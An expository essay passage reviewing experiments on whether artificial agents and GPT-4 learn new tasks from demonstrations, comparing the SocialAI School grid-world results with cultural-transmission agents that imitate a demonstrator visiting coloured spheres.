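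A learner may know one device well and still be unable to learn about the next one from a demonstration. Lange and Kording point out that people readily apply what they know about cups to bowls. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) built simple grid worlds to test whether artificial learners can similarly transfer social skills to new objects. The learner has to get an apple, usually with help from a scripted character.

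In one experiment, a character pointed to the correct one of two objects. The learners trained with pointing on five kinds of object, such as boxes and levers, and practised separately on a single door with no character present. They succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time in training. When the character pointed to one of two doors, they succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

In a second experiment, the character used an object to get an apple, ate it and put everything back, and the learner then had to use the object in the same way. One version of the learner mastered all the training objects by ignoring the character and working out each object for itself. Another, which got a larger bonus for seeing new things, focused so much on the character that it neglected the task. Neither could use a door after watching the character open one. The first version's perfect training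 score had nothing to do with the demonstrations, which is why testers need to use a new object.

Kovač and colleagues also ran an experiment in which two partners pass a marble along. Earlier research had found that children who have played one role learn the other faster, while apes do not. Artificial learners that had played the partner's role did no better than others that had practised the same movements alone.

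Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, had much more success. Their agents could imitate a human in a new simulated landscape straight away, without any human data in training. The preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes the task, in which the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't given. With five spheres, a random order is right one time in 12. A demonstrator who knows the order leads the way and then disappears, and the agent has to carry on from memory.

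An agent might do better after a demonstration simply because another agent's presence changes its behavior. To rule this out, the researchers made a sequence and its reverse equally rewarding, and had the demonstrator show only one. The agent consistently used the sequence it had seen. If it had worked out the answer for itself, it should have used the other one about half the time.

The training combined a memory, a knowledgeable demonstrator who sometimes left, a task that drew the agent's attention to the demonstrator, and increasingly varied landscapes. It also mattered that the demonstrator knew something the agent couldn't see. Such hidden knowledge causes a lot of trouble for a clone, but it gives an agent trained by reinforcement learning a reason to watch others. The preprint proves that, in a simple world where the agent sees everything relevant to its reward, reinforcement learning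 gives it no reason to attend to a demonstrator.

The two projects' results conflict less than they appear to, because the projects tested different kinds of generalization. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents faced new landscapes and new orders, but the objects were always spheres and the task was always of the same kind. Kovač and colleagues' learner had to use a kind of object that it had never used with a demonstrator, after training on only five other kinds. The sphere task also tests memory and imitation more than causal knowledge, since an agent can repeat a route perfectly without knowing why it earns a reward.

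Kovač and colleagues suggested that large pretrained models might do better, but their own trial with GPT-4 was inconclusive. When a character named the colour of the right box, GPT-4 opened that box in 75 per cent of 20 trials, but in only 55 per cent when its worked examples had involved other objects, a difference of four trials. GPT-4 is now several generations old. Models have since become much better at finding out by experiment which objects operate a machine, and GPT-6 Astra has learned from a record of an operator's corrections. A proper repeat of the SocialAI test would give a current model a device that nobody has written about and compare its performance with and without a demonstration.
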